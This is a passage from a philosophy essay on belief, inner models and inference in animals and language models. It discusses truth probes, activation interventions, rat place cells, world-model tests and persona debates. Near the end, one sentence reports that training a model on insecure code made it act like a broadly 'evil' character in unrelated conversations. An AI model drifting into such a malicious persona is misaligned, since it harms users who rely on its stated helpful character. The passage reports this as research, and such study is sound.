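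In a toy model with two activations, two true sentences might produce (3, 1) and (4, 2), and two false ones (1, 3) and (2, 4). Subtracting the second number from the first gives 2 for each true sentence and −2 for each false one. Training finds such a rule automatically, even though the recordings from a real model contain thousands of numbers.

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that were highly accurate on their own sets of sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that those sets contained no negations, so they tested the probes on sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Their later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein 2024), reports that accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about what random guessing would achieve, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences.

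The probes had evidently learned something that correlated with truth in the original sentences. It might have been whether the main words belong together, as they do in "Paris is not the capital of France". Adding negations to the training set does not remove the general problem, because many other properties correlate with truth in any set of settled facts, such as being easy to confirm online or being believed by most Westerners.

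In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues trained a probe without labels to give consistent answers, meaning opposite verdicts on a sentence and its negation. Levinstein and Herrmann found that this method was fragile too. A probe could be consistent while tracking something other than truth, such as what is "true according to most Westerners".

These results show that two early methods failed on models that developers have long since replaced, and a failed probe is weak evidence that a model has no state that tracks truth. They remain useful for showing what a successful probe would have to get right.

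### Changing the activations

Even a perfect probe would not show that the model uses the information the probe finds, because activations can carry information that no other part of the model uses. To test for use, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes as predicted. For example, after the word "People", a model should give "are" a higher probability than "is". Researchers can find the activations that seem to mark "People" as plural and change them to the pattern for a singular noun. If "is" then becomes more probable than "are", the model was using those activations, at least in part, to choose the verb.

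Othello-GPT, the board-game network described earlier, passed a test of this kind. In Othello, players put black or white discs on a board, and a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. If a row contains an empty square, then a white disc, then a black one, Black can play on the empty square. If the white disc were black, there would be nothing to trap in that row. When researchers changed the colour of a disc in the network's record of the board, its predictions changed to match the altered board, so it was using that record much as the ants use their record of where they are.

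Truth is a harder case, because a true belief doesn't have to lead to any particular word. Someone who wants to deceive you needs true beliefs as much as someone who wants to help you, but the two will say different things. In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark asked a model to decide whether statements such as "Paris is in France" were true, and shifted its activations along a direction that seemed to separate true statements from false ones. The shifts could make the model treat true statements as false, and vice versa. This is better evidence than any probe can provide, but the model's only task was to label sentences.

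Researchers have since intervened on much larger systems. In the 2025 work on Claude 3.5 Haiku mentioned earlier, they changed the states that carried particular facts, and the model's answers changed to match. These experiments are stronger evidence that inner states guide behaviour than any experiment with a board game, but they do not show that a model has one general way of marking a sentence as true.

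### Four criteria and an umbrella

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for calling a state in a language model belief-like. Each is a matter of degree. Their example of a model choosing what to carry in the rain can illustrate all four, if we suppose a probe has found a state that seems to mark "umbrellas keep people dry" as true.

- **Accuracy.** The probe should read this sentence as true and "umbrellas make people wet" as false, and it should do well on other facts that the model can be expected to know. The model may still have false beliefs about harder questions.

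- **Coherence.** "People stay dry under umbrellas" should get the same verdict, and "umbrellas do not keep people dry" the opposite one. If the probe reads off degrees of confidence and gives the original sentence 0.95, it should give the negation about 0.05. It should also cope with combinations such as "umbrellas keep people dry and Paris is in France". The early truth probes failed here.

- **Uniformity.** The same method should work for sentences about cities, numbers and plants. Marks and Tegmark found some evidence against this, because the direction that separated true from false differed even between positive and negative statements about cities.

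- **Use.** Someone tells the model that it is raining, that they do not want to get wet, and that they can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. It recommends the umbrella. If researchers push the state towards "false", the model should switch to the newspaper.

If the model chose the newspaper in the last test, that would suggest the intervention had changed a belief-like state and left the rest of the model's reasoning in place. A newspaper is a sensible choice for someone who wants to stay dry but no longer trusts umbrellas. If the model instead recommended the apple or produced gibberish, the researchers might just have damaged it.

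No single criterion is enough. A state could be accurate and coherent without affecting the model's output, or affect the output without having anything to do with truth. A state that met all four criteria would be much harder to dismiss as a mere trigger, since it would guide many different answers and could be wrong about one subject while being right about another.

Realists should hesitate, however, to adopt the list as a definition of belief. It is better understood as a guide to finding evidence of belief. Herrmann and Levinstein say they want criteria that are useful to people who study models, and they require uniformity partly because researchers could not find or work with a state that took a different form for every subject. But if a model has strong content, it has that content whether or not anyone can decode it. A model that stored its beliefs in many different forms would be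 harder to study, but it would still have beliefs.

Their reasons for looking inside models have also weakened a little. In 2024 they thought a model's behaviour was too limited to reveal stable beliefs, partly because models did not make long-term plans. Language agents now carry out long tasks, so researchers can compare what a model's activations suggest with what it does over many steps.

### What each side concedes about guidance

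Deflationists about content accept that real inner states steer behaviour, and that their success in doing so depends on how they are connected to the world. The experiments with ants on stilts and the interventions on Othello-GPT are consistent with Egan's view that the content of such states is a gloss. A deflationist who denied that the ant's vectors matched places, or that Othello-GPT used its record of the board, would be wrong about the science. On this view, though, calling the ant's state a false representation of home is optional.

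Realists concede that a state can steer behaviour without representing anything. Many of them respond to the firing pin and Beer's simulated creature by requiring something more, such as a structure that matches the world or an ability to detect errors. They can also grant that a full causal account would predict where a displaced ant will search. But they claim that such an account describes how the ant comes to be wrong, and so gives no reason to deny that it is wrong.

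Dispositionalists about belief can accept either description of the ant. For Schwitzgebel, a state that guides one kind of behaviour provides at most a small part of the pattern that makes someone a believer. The ant's vectors guide it to food and back, and sometimes from one feeder to another. A state in a language model that affected only the model's answers to true-or-false questions would guide even less behaviour.

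## Inner models run ahead of action

A desert ant uses its record of where home is while travelling there, whereas a person can plan tomorrow's errands without leaving the kitchen. Many realists think that such simulation, which doesn't depend on current input, is better evidence of representation than a record that only guides current movement.

### Four places on a map

Realists usually have in mind a kind of inner model called a structural representation. The relations among the parts of the representation's vehicle match the relations among the parts of its target, and the system that uses the representation exploits this match.

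Suppose Maria's home, the bank, the library and a café stand at the corners of a rectangle. The bank is 300 m east of her home, the library is 400 m north of the bank, and the café is 400 m north of her home. She has a map on which 1 cm stands for 100 m. If d(a, b) is the distance in centimetres between two marks, f takes each mark to the place it stands for, and D is the distance in metres between two places, then

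D(f(a), f(b)) = 100 × d(a, b).

For example, the marks for home and the library are 5 cm apart, and the library is 500 m from home in a straight line.

Now suppose the printer swapped the names of the bank and the library.

| Pair | Real distance | Distance according to the swapped map |
|---|---|---|
| Home and bank | 300 m | 500 m |
| Home and library | 500 m | 300 m |
| Café and bank | 500 m | 300 m |
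| Café and library | 300 m | 500 m |
| Bank and library | 400 m | 400 m |
| Home and café | 400 m | 400 m |

The map still has the same four names, but four of the six distances between them are wrong. If Maria uses it to walk from home to the library, she will go 300 m east and arrive at the bank. If the town's bank and library were swapped, the same walk would take her to the library. So the map's accuracy depends on how its parts are arranged. The user also has to rely on the right relations between those parts. The word "café" is shorter than "library", but that difference doesn't help anyone find their way.

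The main objection is that such matches are too easy to find. If the printer had swapped home with the bank and the café with the library, all six distances would still be right, so the distances alone do not determine which mark stands for which place. Even a thermostat seems to qualify. Its metal strip bends as it warms, so the order of the strip's positions matches the order of the temperatures, and the thermostat uses this match to control the heating. Facchin uses the thermostat to argue that structural representations are not so different from mere receptors.

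Realists can answer part of this by looking at how a system acquired and uses its map. Maria's map came from a survey that matched each mark to a place in her town. They can also say that representation comes in degrees, since a map preserves many relations and the strip preserves very few. The clearest difference is that the strip can't bend to show what would happen if somebody opened a window.

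The room's temperature acts on a working thermostat's strip all the time, so we can treat the strip as a mere receptor, like a firing pin. When Maria plans in her kitchen, she receives no signals from the library. If her plan works anyway, the explanation must include something already in her head that is arranged in the right way. Use apart from current input is therefore stronger evidence that a state represents something. The creature has to use the state, because a state can continue without input and do nothing more, as a guitar string does after someone plucks it.

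### Paths in a resting rat

A place cell is a cell in the hippocampus that fires when an animal is in a particular spot. Suppose cell A fires by the door, B in the middle of the room and C by the food. If A, B and C fire in that order as a rat moves, researchers can infer that it has gone from the door to the food. If the cells fire in that order while the rat is sitting by the door, they trace a path that it has not yet taken.

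Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, looked for such sequences in four rats. Each rat searched for liquid chocolate in a 2 m by 2 m arena with 36 wells. On every trial, the chocolate appeared first in an unpredictable well and then in a "home" well, which changed only from one day to the next. The rats reached the home well sooner and by shorter routes than the unpredictable wells, so they evidently remembered where it was. During the first 19 trials of each day, the unpredictable well was different each time, so every trip back to the home well was a new combination of start and goal.

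The researchers recorded up to 250 cells at once. They found 2,028 bursts of activity that occurred while the rats were still and traced smooth paths through the arena. The paths were between 40 cm and 2 m long, and the bursts lasted about a tenth of a second on average. When a rat was away from the home well, the paths ended at that well more often than at any other. They also matched the route the rat was about to take better than the one it had just taken, even in the first 19 trials. When the rat was about to go somewhere other than the home well, the paths still tended to match its next route, and the home well was less prominent in them.

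To check whether the paths could be accidental, the researchers scrambled which cell was which. By this test, all 2,028 paths were very unlikely to be due to chance. The order of firing therefore carried information about routes before the rat moved. However, fewer than half of the candidate bursts in each session met the researchers' criteria for a path. The arena also had no barriers, so the experiment didn't show whether rats can plan a way round an obstacle.

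It also didn't show that the sequences help the rat to choose. They might merely accompany a choice that another part of the brain has made. In 2019, Hutto and Miguel Segundo-Ortin warned against assuming that the brain uses such activity as a stand-in for the available routes. Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, gave some reason to think that the brain does use the map. They stimulated a small number of place cells for important locations in a virtual environment, and this was enough to bias what the animals did. But stimulating the cells for one location doesn't reproduce a sequence that runs through a route. *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* (2026) comes closer to testing such sequences. It examined the three seconds before animals set off and found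 that sequences in the hippocampus differed according to where the animals were about to go.

Another way to test whether rats control these patterns is to reward the rats for producing them. In *Volitional activation of remote place representations with a hippocampal brain-machine interface*, Lai, Tanaka and colleagues (2023) had rats run on a ball to reach goals in a virtual arena. After about 40 minutes, they trained a computer program to work out a rat's location from the activity of its place cells. Then they disconnected the ball from the virtual arena. In the "Jumper" task, the program moved the rat's viewpoint to whatever location the rat's brain activity indicated, so the rat could reach the goal only by producing the pattern for a location other than its current one.

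Three rats managed this and a fourth failed. The successful rats took 15.1 seconds on average to reach a goal, compared with 6.9 seconds when running, though the processing itself added a few seconds. In 10 of 161 trials they reached it without moving at all. Scrambling either the cells or the goals made the simulated journeys much longer, so neither a general rise in activity nor random wandering through the map can explain the result. In the other task, "Jedi", the rats stayed at the centre of the arena and used their place cells to move an object to the goal and hold it there. One rat did this for 44 seconds while keeping the ball still.

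The results didn't depend on the brief bursts Pfeiffer and Foster studied, which often occur when rats are at rest. The fast sequences in those bursts look like planned routes, but nobody knows whether rats control them. Lai's rats did control their patterns, but they could see the goal and watch the screen respond, so their activity wasn't entirely independent of current input. A 2025 study, *Closed-loop modulation of remote hippocampal representations with neurofeedback*, gave rats no specific cue for the place the experimenters had chosen as the target. The rats still learned to activate the pattern for that place, and they changed the pattern when the target changed. Their activity usually jumped straight to the target, which is more like remembering a place than trying out a route.

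### Good predictions and bad maps

A network that gives good directions might have an inner map, or it might have learned which turns usually follow which. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) describes a test in which researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the next turn in Manhattan taxi rides recorded as lists of turns. The researchers reconstructed the street map that each network's predictions implied. These maps looked little like the real one, and the networks' route planning broke down when the researchers introduced detours, whereas a driver with an accurate map could have looked for another route.

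Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used planets instead of taxis. They trained a network on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and it predicted new orbits almost perfectly (R², a measure on which 1 is perfect, was above 0.9999). Next they trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law,

F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and r is the distance between them. If r doubles, the force falls to a quarter. A network that already relied on Newtonian mechanics should have learned this from a few examples.

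It did not. The researchers searched for the formula that best described its predictions in each of five samples of solar systems, and found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One formula contained a single mass and no distance, so moving the planet further from the sun would have made no difference. They found the right law every time with a program that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

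Vafa and his colleagues also used a much simpler test, in which a marker moves along a line of five positions. Starting from position 1, the moves "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both lead to position 2. A network that tracks position should treat these two lists of moves alike when it learns any new task that depends only on position. The transformer's top prediction was always a legal move, but it scored only 0.48 out of 1 for treating such lists alike. An older type of network that carries a running state from one step to the next scored 0.78. The failure is therefore due partly to the transformer and not just to learning from prediction.

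The same team found that networks trained on Othello often recovered just enough of the board to determine the legal moves. This makes a network's record of the board look less like a general model of the game. The finding is consistent with the interventions on Othello-GPT, since a network can use such a record to predict moves without using it for anything else.

I think the orbit test shows less about belief than it might seem to. Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses before Newton was born. He would have failed the force test too, but he still had beliefs about planets. A follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), suggests that the comparison is apt. Its transformer fitted ellipses to the orbits when it had a long record of past positions. When it could see only the last two positions, probes found Newtonian forces in its activations instead. Two successive positions give a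 planet's location and velocity, which are needed to predict its next position with Newton's laws. An ellipse matches the shape of an orbit, so on a structural account the network with the longer record might represent the path but not the forces. The evidence is limited because the follow-up used simpler data than Vafa's team did, and a probe can find information that a network doesn't use.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

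None of these experiments tested whether a language model looks ahead as it writes. Research on Claude 3.5 Haiku, published by its developer Anthropic in March 2025, gives some evidence that this model did. Researchers gave it the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". They found that states for rhyming words, including "rabbit" and "habit", were active before the model had written any of the second line.

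Without intervention, the model wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" state, it wrote one ending in "habit". When they inserted a state for "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which did not rhyme. The intervention also changed the words leading up to the ending, so the model had been using the state to prepare for a word it had not yet written.

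This is good evidence against the idea that a language model never plans beyond the next word. It is weaker evidence of an inner model in the relevant sense, because the researchers found a state for the planned word, "rabbit", but not a series of inner steps leading to it. That state also doesn't need parts that match the parts of anything. Claude 3.5 Haiku was a small model that Anthropic has since replaced. Newer models often write out a plan before they answer, but like the notes of the Smallville characters, a written plan reveals little about the structure of the states inside the network.

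### Simulation and role-play

People often say that a chatbot "simulates" a pirate when it talks like one, meaning that it plays a role. Role-play is different from running an inner model before acting. A rat that runs through a route in its head before moving isn't playing anyone, and a language model can talk like a pirate without having an inner model of a ship. When a system does both, it is hard to say whether the system or the character would have the belief.

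Suppose Maria tells a chatbot that the library closes at six, then asks it to play a librarian who wrongly thinks the library closes at five. The chatbot says, "We close at five." To stay in character, it may have to keep track of the real closing time so that it consistently gives the wrong one. If anything here has a belief about the library, it could be the librarian character, the network or something else.

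Murray Shanahan, a researcher at Google DeepMind and Imperial College London, helped to develop the view that a language model plays characters. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe this view as holding that the model can play a wide range of characters, including the helpful assistant, but is itself deeply unlike an individual agent. The belief that the library closes at five would then belong to the librarian character, much as Romeo, not the actor playing him, believes that Juliet is dead. The model might not even be playing one particular librarian, since many librarians could say "We close at five" and Shanahan allows that a model may play many characters at once. He doesn't think this settles every question about the characters, and in *Simulacra as conscious exotica* (2024) he asks whether it could ever make sense to call such "mere" imitations conscious.

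Chalmers disagrees about the assistant. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* quotes him as saying Claude "doesn't role-play the assistant, it realizes the assistant." In reply, Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, asked what a model is doing when it continues a transcript in which John F. Kennedy says when he was born. It would be odd to say that the model realizes Kennedy, but it produces his lines in much the same way as the assistant's. Chalmers can answer that developers train a model to be the assistant by default, whereas the Kennedy character lasts only as long as the transcript. That difference is real, but it may be one of degree.

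Part of the trouble is that researchers use "roleplay" in many different and potentially contradictory ways, as Dung and Thormann (2026) point out. *Fictionalism about Personas* distinguishes the claim that a model has a persona's mental states from the claim that the persona is a fictional character the model generates. It favors the second, partly on the grounds that there is no apparent way for training to produce the mental states.

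### Which entity has the belief

Even if the assistant is more than a character, we have to say what it is. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon 2025) sets out four candidates that Chalmers considers. The first is the model itself, but the same model takes part in many conversations. If Maria tells it that the library closes at six and someone in another conversation tells it five, the model would apparently believe both. The second is the hardware, but a conversation can move from a server in New York to one in Texas, and each server handles many conversations at once. The third is a "virtual instance", the model as it runs in one conversation, whatever machines it runs on.

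Chalmers rejects the virtual instance because a service can switch models partway through a conversation, and the user still seems to be talking to the same thing. He chooses the "thread", a series of instances, each of which takes over the conversation so far from the one before. He summarizes the thing we talk to as a virtual entity bound to a conversation's memory. Maria and the other user are then talking to different entities, and neither entity contradicts itself. Chalmers claims only that such an entity has quasi-beliefs, so if there are real beliefs here as well, they would belong to the thread. He can also account for the librarian, because the thread quasi-believes that the library closes at six and will say so if Maria ends the game.

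Congdon objects that an instruction to act as a villain can instantly reverse a model's quasi-beliefs, which makes them look more like predictions tied to a context than like a state of mind. This seems too quick, because an actor's lines also change completely when she gets a new part, and we find out what she believes by talking to her afterwards. The objection would be a good one if the model often stayed in character without meaning to, but it would lose much of its force if the model returned to its earlier answers whenever the role-play ended.

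Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, doubts that anything lasts through a conversation. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he thinks the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect successive steps too loosely, and he calls the persisting interlocutor an illusion. They reply that the network also passes along intermediate results, in the form of vectors that it stores for each token and can use later through attention. When Llama 3 70B, a model much smaller than today's leading ones, predicts what follows the 101st token, it draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 such links, each carrying 128 numbers. This is partly why they prefer the virtual instance to the thread. On that view, if a service switched models while Maria was talking, one possible believer would stop and another would take over.

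Birch replies that the same model could rebuild all those vectors from the transcript, so they hold nothing that the transcript and the weights don't determine. Whether this matters depends on what it takes for a belief to last. For a realist who looks for an inner state with a causal role, the stored vectors are the right kind of thing to examine, even if the model could rebuild them.

Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously the idea that personas could be the believers, either within one conversation or across all of a model's conversations. Researchers have found directions in a network's activations that correspond to personas. In other experiments, training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure computer code, made it behave like a broadly "evil" character in unrelated conversations. A character with a stable mechanism behind it is less fleeting than Shanahan suggests, and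 the assistant could have beliefs that not every other character the model can play would share.

### What each side concedes about simulation

Deflationists about content can accept that rats have inner models that run when the rat is still, and that the match between these models and the arena helps to explain why the rat finds the chocolate. The match is a fact about the rat, not just a way of describing it, since scrambling the cells destroys the match. Egan can add this fact to the causal facts and still treat "a path to the home well" as a gloss. She can also say that the sequences might arise because cells that fire one after another as the rat explores become linked, so that activity later runs along the same chain without input. But she can't say that the sequence is simply a response to the well, because the rat is somewhere else and may never have taken that route.

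Realists can accept all of this as an account of how a brain acquires a map. But they must concede that structure alone doesn't determine what the map is about, as the rectangle showed, and that a system can predict very well without containing the model we expected.

Pragmatists accept inner models but deny that they have strong content. Pesonen (2026), in *Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling*, argues that mental models have reusable parts that stand for objects and relations, but need no determinate reference or truth conditions. He compares them to scientific models. Ecologists use a pair of equations to study how predator and prey numbers rise and fall, even though the equations leave out so much that they are literally false of any real forest. He judges a model by whether it supports inferences adequate for its user's purpose.

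A realist will ask why a model is adequate. Maria's swapped map is inadequate for finding the library because its distances are wrong, which sounds a lot like inaccuracy. Pesonen can answer that Maria's purpose determines which relations have to be right. The map of the London Underground distorts distances, but it works well for changing trains because it gets the order of the stations right. For Egan, the purposes that matter when we assign a content belong to the people doing the explaining, but a rat planning a route has its own purpose, whether or not a scientist is watching. Pesonen can therefore treat a model's adequacy as a fact about the rat while leaving it open whether the model is about "chocolate" or "food".

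Schwitzgebel and other deflationists don't think belief requires an inner model, but the tests on networks are still relevant to their view. If the Manhattan network believed that a certain avenue ran north, we should be able to predict what it would do when a street closed. Its planning broke down at the first detours, so attributing beliefs about streets to it predicts only its behaviour on ordinary routes.

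## Inference in animals and AI systems

An inner map can guide Maria to the library, but she needs inference to conclude from "the library closes at six" and "it is half past six" that the library is shut. Of the three capacities, inference is the hardest to describe without mentioning content. A biologist can describe how an ant's vectors steer it, or how a rat's cells fire in the order of a route, without saying whether any of this activity is true or false. But a deductive inference is valid only if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and only things with content can be true.

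### Following a rule

Association depends on which things have occurred together, but inference also works on premises that nobody has combined before. If Maria hears for the first time that a bakery closes at noon, she can conclude at one o'clock that it is shut.

The disjunctive syllogism is a simple rule of inference: A or B; not A; therefore B. A computer can follow it without information about what A and B mean. Whenever its memory contains one string of the form "X or Y" and another of the form "not X", it adds "Y". Realists and deflationists about content can agree on this but disagree about why the rule works. Realists say that the strings have meanings and that their structure reflects those meanings, so a process that responds only to structure will lead from truths to truths. Deflationists can treat the computer like Egan's adding machine. Its causal process never leads from truth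 to falsehood under a certain interpretation, which a theorist adopts because it is useful.

The way a system moves between states can rule out some readings of a logical symbol. If someone read the computer's "or" as "if … then", for example, the computer would go from "if it rains, the match is off" and "it is not raining" to "the match is off", which does not follow. The way it moves between states does much less to narrow down the meanings of X and Y, which could be about cups, cricket or companies.

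Some philosophers think inference requires more than following a rule. Paul Boghossian holds that a person who infers must take her premises to support her conclusion, which may exclude animals as well as simple computers. But "these premises support this conclusion" looks like another premise, a problem that goes back to a puzzle Lewis Carroll published in 1895. She would then have to take the enlarged set of premises to support the conclusion, and so on forever. At some point she must simply draw the conclusion. Boghossian can answer that taking premises to support a conclusion doesn't mean accepting another premise, but then it is less clear why a creature without language could not do it.

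### Two cups and four cups

In the two-cup task, which the psychologist Josep Call introduced in 2004, some members of many species see that one cup is empty and then look for the hidden food in the other. An animal can arrive at this choice in several ways.

- The animal avoids cups that it has seen to be empty, and takes whatever is left.
- It thinks "maybe there is food in A" and, separately, "maybe there is food in B". The sight of the empty cup A removes the first thought and leaves the second as it was.
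- It thinks "the food is in A or B", learns that it is not in A, and concludes that it must be in B.

Only the third account implies that the animal becomes more confident that B contains the reward when it sees that A is empty. In *The Emergence of Reasoning by the Disjunctive Syllogism in Early Childhood*, Mody and Carey (2016) used four cups and two rewards to distinguish this account from the others. One reward goes into A or B, and the other into C or D. The experimenter then shows that A is empty, so B must contain a reward, while C and D each have a 50% chance of containing one.

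Susan Carey, a developmental psychologist at Harvard, and her colleague Brian Leahy later proposed another strategy. A child might imagine one location for each reward and treat it as the actual location. After seeing that A is empty, the child imagines one reward in B and the other in, say, C. Both B and C then seem certain to the child, who picks either one.

| Strategy | Chooses B | Gets a reward |
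|---|---|---|
| Eliminating A and concluding that B is certain | 100% | 100% |
| Imagining one location for each reward | 50% | 75% |
| Treating B, C and D as equally possible | 33% | 67% |

As the last column shows, an animal that imagines a single location for each reward still gets food three times out of four, so it might never learn to do better.

Chimpanzees chose B about half the time, according to a 2022 study by Jan Engelmann and colleagues. They did no better with three cups, where one reward goes into a single cup and another into one of a pair. That version requires no elimination, so they may have difficulty distinguishing what is certain from what is only possible. Stephen Ferrigno and colleagues (2021) tested olive baboons with four cups and found moderate success, again at roughly 50%.

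Griffin, a grey parrot, did far better. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues report that when Irene Pepperberg and her team (2019) gave him a modified four-cup task with cashews as the reward, he chose the certain cup on nearly every trial, compared with a chance rate of 33%. He also outperformed five-year-old children.

Griffin is only one bird, and he is not a perfect example of a mind without language because Pepperberg had taught him some English words. A rule such as "choose the partner of the empty cup" would also produce a perfect score. To test for this rule, an experimenter could remove the cashew from A in full view and then show that A is empty. A bird following the rule would still choose B, but a bird that kept track of the reward would choose C or D.

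### Whether animals have "or" and "not"

Carey (2023) argues in *Do nonlinguistic creatures deploy mental symbols for logical connectives in reasoning?* that no experiment of this kind provides good evidence for logical symbols in animals or babies. In the two-cup task, 15-month-olds chose the empty container half the time, although they wanted the toy and remembered it. Infants succeeded at 17 months, by which age children learning French or Hungarian already understand words for "not" and "no". Infants of 14 months could also learn that a person always reached for a ball, but not that she always avoided it. If they had a general symbol for "not", they should have been able to learn the second pattern too.

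Carey offers a simpler explanation of why 12-month-olds appear to reason by elimination. Infants saw a snake and a ball go behind a screen, and then a cup scooped up one of them without revealing which. When the snake reappeared from behind the screen, they expected the ball to be in the cup. An infant could do this by keeping a record of each object and matching the records to the objects as they appear, without needing to think "it is the snake or the ball".

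Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, in *The Language of Thought Hypothesis as a Working Hypothesis in Cognitive Science*, answer that adults' eyes move and their pupils widen just as infants' do during the task with the snake and the ball. If infants only match records to objects, adults presumably do too, even though they can use the disjunctive syllogism. They also ask why children who have learned "not" at 17 months would still choose the certain cup only half the time until age three. Limits on memory might hide an ability to reason. When researchers replaced the cups with transparent gumball machines, which demand less memory, three-year-olds chose correctly about 90% of the time.

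Evidence from chimpanzees also challenges Carey's account. Engelmann's team put food in one of two boxes and let chimpanzees open either or both by pulling ropes. If a chimpanzee pulled only one rope, the other box dropped out of reach. The chimpanzees usually pulled both ropes when the boxes were opaque, but only one when they were transparent. A chimpanzee that imagined the food in only one place would have no reason to pull both ropes. This seems to be good evidence that chimpanzees can consider two possibilities at once. However, it doesn't show that they connect the possibilities with "or", so that ruling out one makes the other certain.

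Carey writes in her summary that animals and babies without language "probably do not make logical inferences", but she ends her commentary by allowing that the question is open, and Quilty-Dunn and his co-authors agree. The parrot's performance is the best evidence that animals make such inferences, and the chimpanzees' choices among cups are the best evidence that they don't.

Carey has to explain where the symbols come from. Fodor thought that learning a concept means forming and testing hypotheses about it, so nobody could learn "or" without already being able to think it. According to Cognition and Culture's *Could preschoolers learn to reason deductively?*, Carey rejects this account. Quilty-Dunn and his co-authors oppose Carey's view, but they do not insist on Fodor's answer either. They allow that children might acquire negation and disjunction by learning words.

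Suppose more parrots pass and controls rule out every simpler habit. This would still leave open how the parrots draw the inference because, as Mody and Carey point out, whether a creature can draw an inference is a separate question from how it represents and computes it. A small invented mechanism illustrates the difference. It has one unit for each of the four cups, with activity between 0 and 1, and its wiring keeps the total for each pair at 1. All four units start at 0.5. When the animal sees that cup A is empty, the first unit drops to 0 and the wiring raises the second to 1, which gives (0, 1, 0.5, 0.5). The animal then reaches for B, the cup with the most active unit.

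This mechanism has no symbol for "or" or "not", yet it always finds the cup that is certain to hold a reward. A deflationist about content can say that it tracks the truth because its wiring happens to suit the way the experimenter hides food. A realist can answer that the wiring carries the information that each pair contains exactly one reward. Both descriptions predict the same choices, so a test of flexibility would be more useful. If the experimenter sometimes put two rewards in the same pair, an animal with symbols could replace one premise, whereas an animal with this mechanism would need new wiring.

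Gallistel, a realist, argued in 2011 that even species very distantly related to humans draw complex inferences from symbolic structures in memory. A later result with honeybees fits his view. Bees that had learned to choose the display with fewer items also chose an empty display over displays with items. Memory of particular displays does not easily explain this. A realist still has to show that the bees applied a rule to a symbol for zero, rather than simply choosing the display with less of something.

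### Saying what an animal believes

Even if an animal reasons, it may be impossible to say exactly what its premises are. In an example from the philosopher Norman Malcolm, a dog chases a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves and climbs a nearby maple, but the dog barks up at the oak. People naturally say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

Donald Davidson pointed out in 1982 that the oak might also be the oldest tree in sight, and the tree the cat climbed last time. Maria could believe the cat was up the oak without believing it was up the oldest tree. It is hard to see what would make one description right for the dog and the other wrong. Davidson thought that having a belief about a tree requires having many other beliefs, such as that trees grow and need water. He also argued that a believer must understand that beliefs can be mistaken, and that this understanding requires language.

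Stephen Stich raised a related doubt in 1979 about a dog called Fido, who seems to believe that there is a bone buried in the yard. But Fido knows nothing about skeletons, and if he would treat a convincing plastic bone the same way, the word "bone" does not seem to capture what he believes. No other English word does much better. Stich thought we must either deny that Fido has beliefs or accept that he has beliefs whose content nobody can state.

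The second option is less strange than it sounds, because English developed to express what people think and probably doesn't have a word for every way in which a dog sorts things. Researchers could find out which objects Fido digs up, which he ignores and what he expects from each, and then invent a word for the category. Adults already accept a loose fit between words and thoughts when they say that a three-year-old believes her mother is a doctor, even though the child may think that doctors are people who own stethoscopes.

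Egan would expect this looseness, because on her view a that-clause only has to pick out the dog's inner state well enough for some purpose. Schwitzgebel can say that the dog partly matches the profile of someone who believes there is a bone in the yard. A realist needs the dog's state to have a content that is definite, or only slightly imprecise, but does not need that content to have an English translation.

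Davidson's other requirement, that a believer must understand that it can be wrong, is harder to accept. A chimpanzee that expects food in a cup, finds none and tries elsewhere has revised what it expects. Davidson would say that it has merely changed state, because it lacks the idea of being wrong. But people also revise most of their expectations without thinking about their own beliefs, and nobody concludes from this that they lack beliefs.

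### From Dallas to Austin

A language model can state its conclusions in English, but it might reach them by association. A model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas could answer "Austin" because the two cities often appear together in text. Or it could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's March 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, traced both routes from "Dallas" to "Austin". One was a direct connection. In the longer route, "Dallas" activated states associated with Texas, which combined with states for naming a capital and made "Austin" more likely. To test the longer route, the researchers replaced the Texas states with those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". The question still mentioned only Dallas, so a direct link between the two Texan cities cannot explain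 that answer.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for such intermediate steps on a larger scale. They measured how a small change to a model's activations affects the probability of each token it might produce, immediately or later. They averaged these effects over a thousand texts to get a direction in the activations for each token. Activations that point strongly in the "spider" direction generally make the model more likely to use the word "spider", even if it doesn't use it in a particular text.

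Researchers gave models the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The "spider" direction was active, although neither the sentence nor the answer contains the word. When they replaced it with the "ant" direction, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with a similar unspoken step, the replacement produced the answer that fit the new direction in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

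Exchanging the animals took effect earlier than exchanging the answers, by about 17% of the network's depth. The model apparently computed the animal before the number. If the "spider" direction had contained some of the answer, "8", from the start, both exchanges should have worked at the same depth.

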